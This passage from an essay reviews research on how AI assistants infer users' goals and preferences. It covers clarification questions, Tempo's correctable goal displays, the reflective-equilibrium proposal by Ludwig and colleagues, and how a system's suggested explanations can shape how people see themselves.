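Dong and colleagues tested their method on the guessing game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It consistently matched or beat the best methods whose thresholds the researchers had tuned by hand for each task. When questions were heavily penalised, its advantage reached 1.36 points on their measure of utility.

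Some tests of such methods use simulated users, who know exactly what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model the user's intended meaning for an ambiguous question and instructs it to answer accordingly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to play a user who gives only the detail requested, in under 20 words, and objects to vague questions. This is a reasonable way to test questions about a missing year or destination, but a poor way to test questions about motives, because a real user may not have a clear answer or may be wrong about her own reasons.

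When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with different backgrounds, it imitated human answers well for questions about articles and email addresses, but not about the ethics of stealing bread.

### Letting the user correct the explanation

Users can also correct a system's interpretation. Tempo, which infers long-term goals from a week of screenshots, shows each goal with the activities, actions and screenshots behind it. Users can reword a goal or activity, move an activity to another goal, merge two entries or delete one.

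The first author tried this on their own data. Tempo had interpreted Slack messages about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper as signs of an effort to become more visible in the research community, but the author knew they were routine administration. The author opened the activity to see which messages had led to the mistake, then deleted it. Tempo reassigned the messages to research work and merged two goals into one.

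Sapkota and colleagues asked their 14 participants to edit goals once with this layered display and once with only the screenshots. Participants rated the layered display almost a point higher on a scale from −3 to 3. 93% found that it showed clearly enough how the system had reached its conclusions, compared with 43% for the screenshots. With only the screenshots, participants could tell that a goal was wrong but often couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

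The two displays came from different versions of Tempo, so their goals also differed, and better goals may explain some of the preference. Two participants preferred the screenshots, partly because the screenshots were simpler.

Some people could reject a goal but not replace it. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted a few alternatives to choose from. Others accepted a goal without looking at the evidence because the goal felt validating, so displaying the evidence could not help them.

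When a user corrects an entry, Tempo keeps her exact wording and lets only her change it. This stops Tempo from reintroducing a mistake she has fixed, but it also preserves any mistake of her own. If she replaces "avoiding a difficult thesis chapter" with "careful preparation", the entry will stay the same even after months of contrary evidence. A Bayesian system would treat her correction as strong evidence and ask her again if her behaviour stopped fitting it. Sapkota and colleagues similarly suggest prompting users to review old goals. Their study included only one editing session, so it does not show whether corrections improve Tempo's later inferences.

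Some large services already let users see and change some of the information stored about them. ChatGPT users can read and delete its saved memories. In late 2025, Instagram introduced a page that lists the topics it has inferred a user likes to watch and lets her add or remove some. A list of topics is quick to correct, but it leaves out the reasons for watching. Someone who removes "cooking" may have lost interest in it or may be trying to watch less.

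Perhaps few people would check a long profile outside a study, since most ignore even short surveys about their intent. Sapkota and colleagues therefore propose showing users only the goals that conflict or that the system is unsure about. They also warn that a readable account of someone's motives may be more sensitive than any one screenshot and needs the same protection as a password.

### Helping people decide what they want

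Editing works best for users who know what they want. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that algorithms should also help people work out what they want, as an alternative to automatically inferring preferences from behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan earlier co-wrote *The Inversion Problem*.

They compare the choice a person makes, *D*, with the choice she would make after careful thought about all the information available at the time, *D**. The difference is her error:

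ε = *D* − *D**

If an employee saves 3% of her salary but would save 8% after careful thought, her error is −5 percentage points. A service that treats every choice as a true preference assumes that this error is always zero. Ordinary recommender systems allow for random errors but assume that they average out. A nudge, such as enrolling all employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction.

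Ludwig and colleagues argue that people differ both in what they want and in the mistakes they make. They call the choice that matches a person's considered judgement a reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. An algorithm can do part of the thinking for the person by explaining the options, predicting their consequences and pointing out common errors of reasoning.

The main example is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme in which employees could talk to a financial adviser and commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Of the 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28% increased their savings at once, 56% chose to start with their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. One default would therefore not have suited everybody, though some employees might have chosen differently on full reflection.

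The paper also describes a classic experiment on money already spent. Researchers asked students to imagine running an aircraft company whose new plane was 90% finished when a rival brought out a better and cheaper one. In this version, 85% of students said they would pay to finish their plane, but most refused when the question left out the earlier spending. Ludwig and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, which advised ignoring the money already spent. They did not test whether this advice would change students' decisions.

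To recognise a considered choice, the proposal suggests showing a small random sample of users other arguments and descriptions of the same options. If their choices stay the same, that is a sign of reflective equilibrium. The proposal acknowledges that this measure is imperfect. A stubborn person may stick to a mistake, and someone who likes two options equally may switch between them without being mistaken. A user may also hold firmly to a preference because an assistant has talked her into it.

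### When a suggestion shapes the answer

An assistant that proposes explanations may change how people see themselves. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing people GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a paragraph. The two groups said yes to the test questions about equally often. This is reassuring about short questions on bread or email addresses, but the overall shares could also have stayed the same if some people had moved towards yes and others towards no. GPT-4 also did not tell anyone what kind of person they were, so the study did not test the effect of such explanations.

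Tempo helps to choose between rival explanations of the same behaviour. One participant said that a version of it used "descriptors that I would never use to describe myself" but should perhaps adopt in future. The system may have noticed something the participant had missed, or it may have supplied an attractive description that the participant would now try to live up to. If the participant's behaviour later came to match the description, both explanations would have predicted it, so further observation could not show which was right.

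Offering the user several explanations, as another participant requested, reduces the influence of any one of them. But the system still controls the list, which may not include the true reason. As suggested for testing profiles, it would help to let the user answer in her own words first and to allow her to reject every option.

Researchers could measure the influence of suggestions by writing two plausible explanations of the same behaviour, showing each user one at random, and asking some weeks later why they acted as they did. If most users gave whichever explanation they had seen, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was true. Their agreement would be much better evidence if they mostly rejected one explanation and accepted the other, and gave the same reason weeks later.
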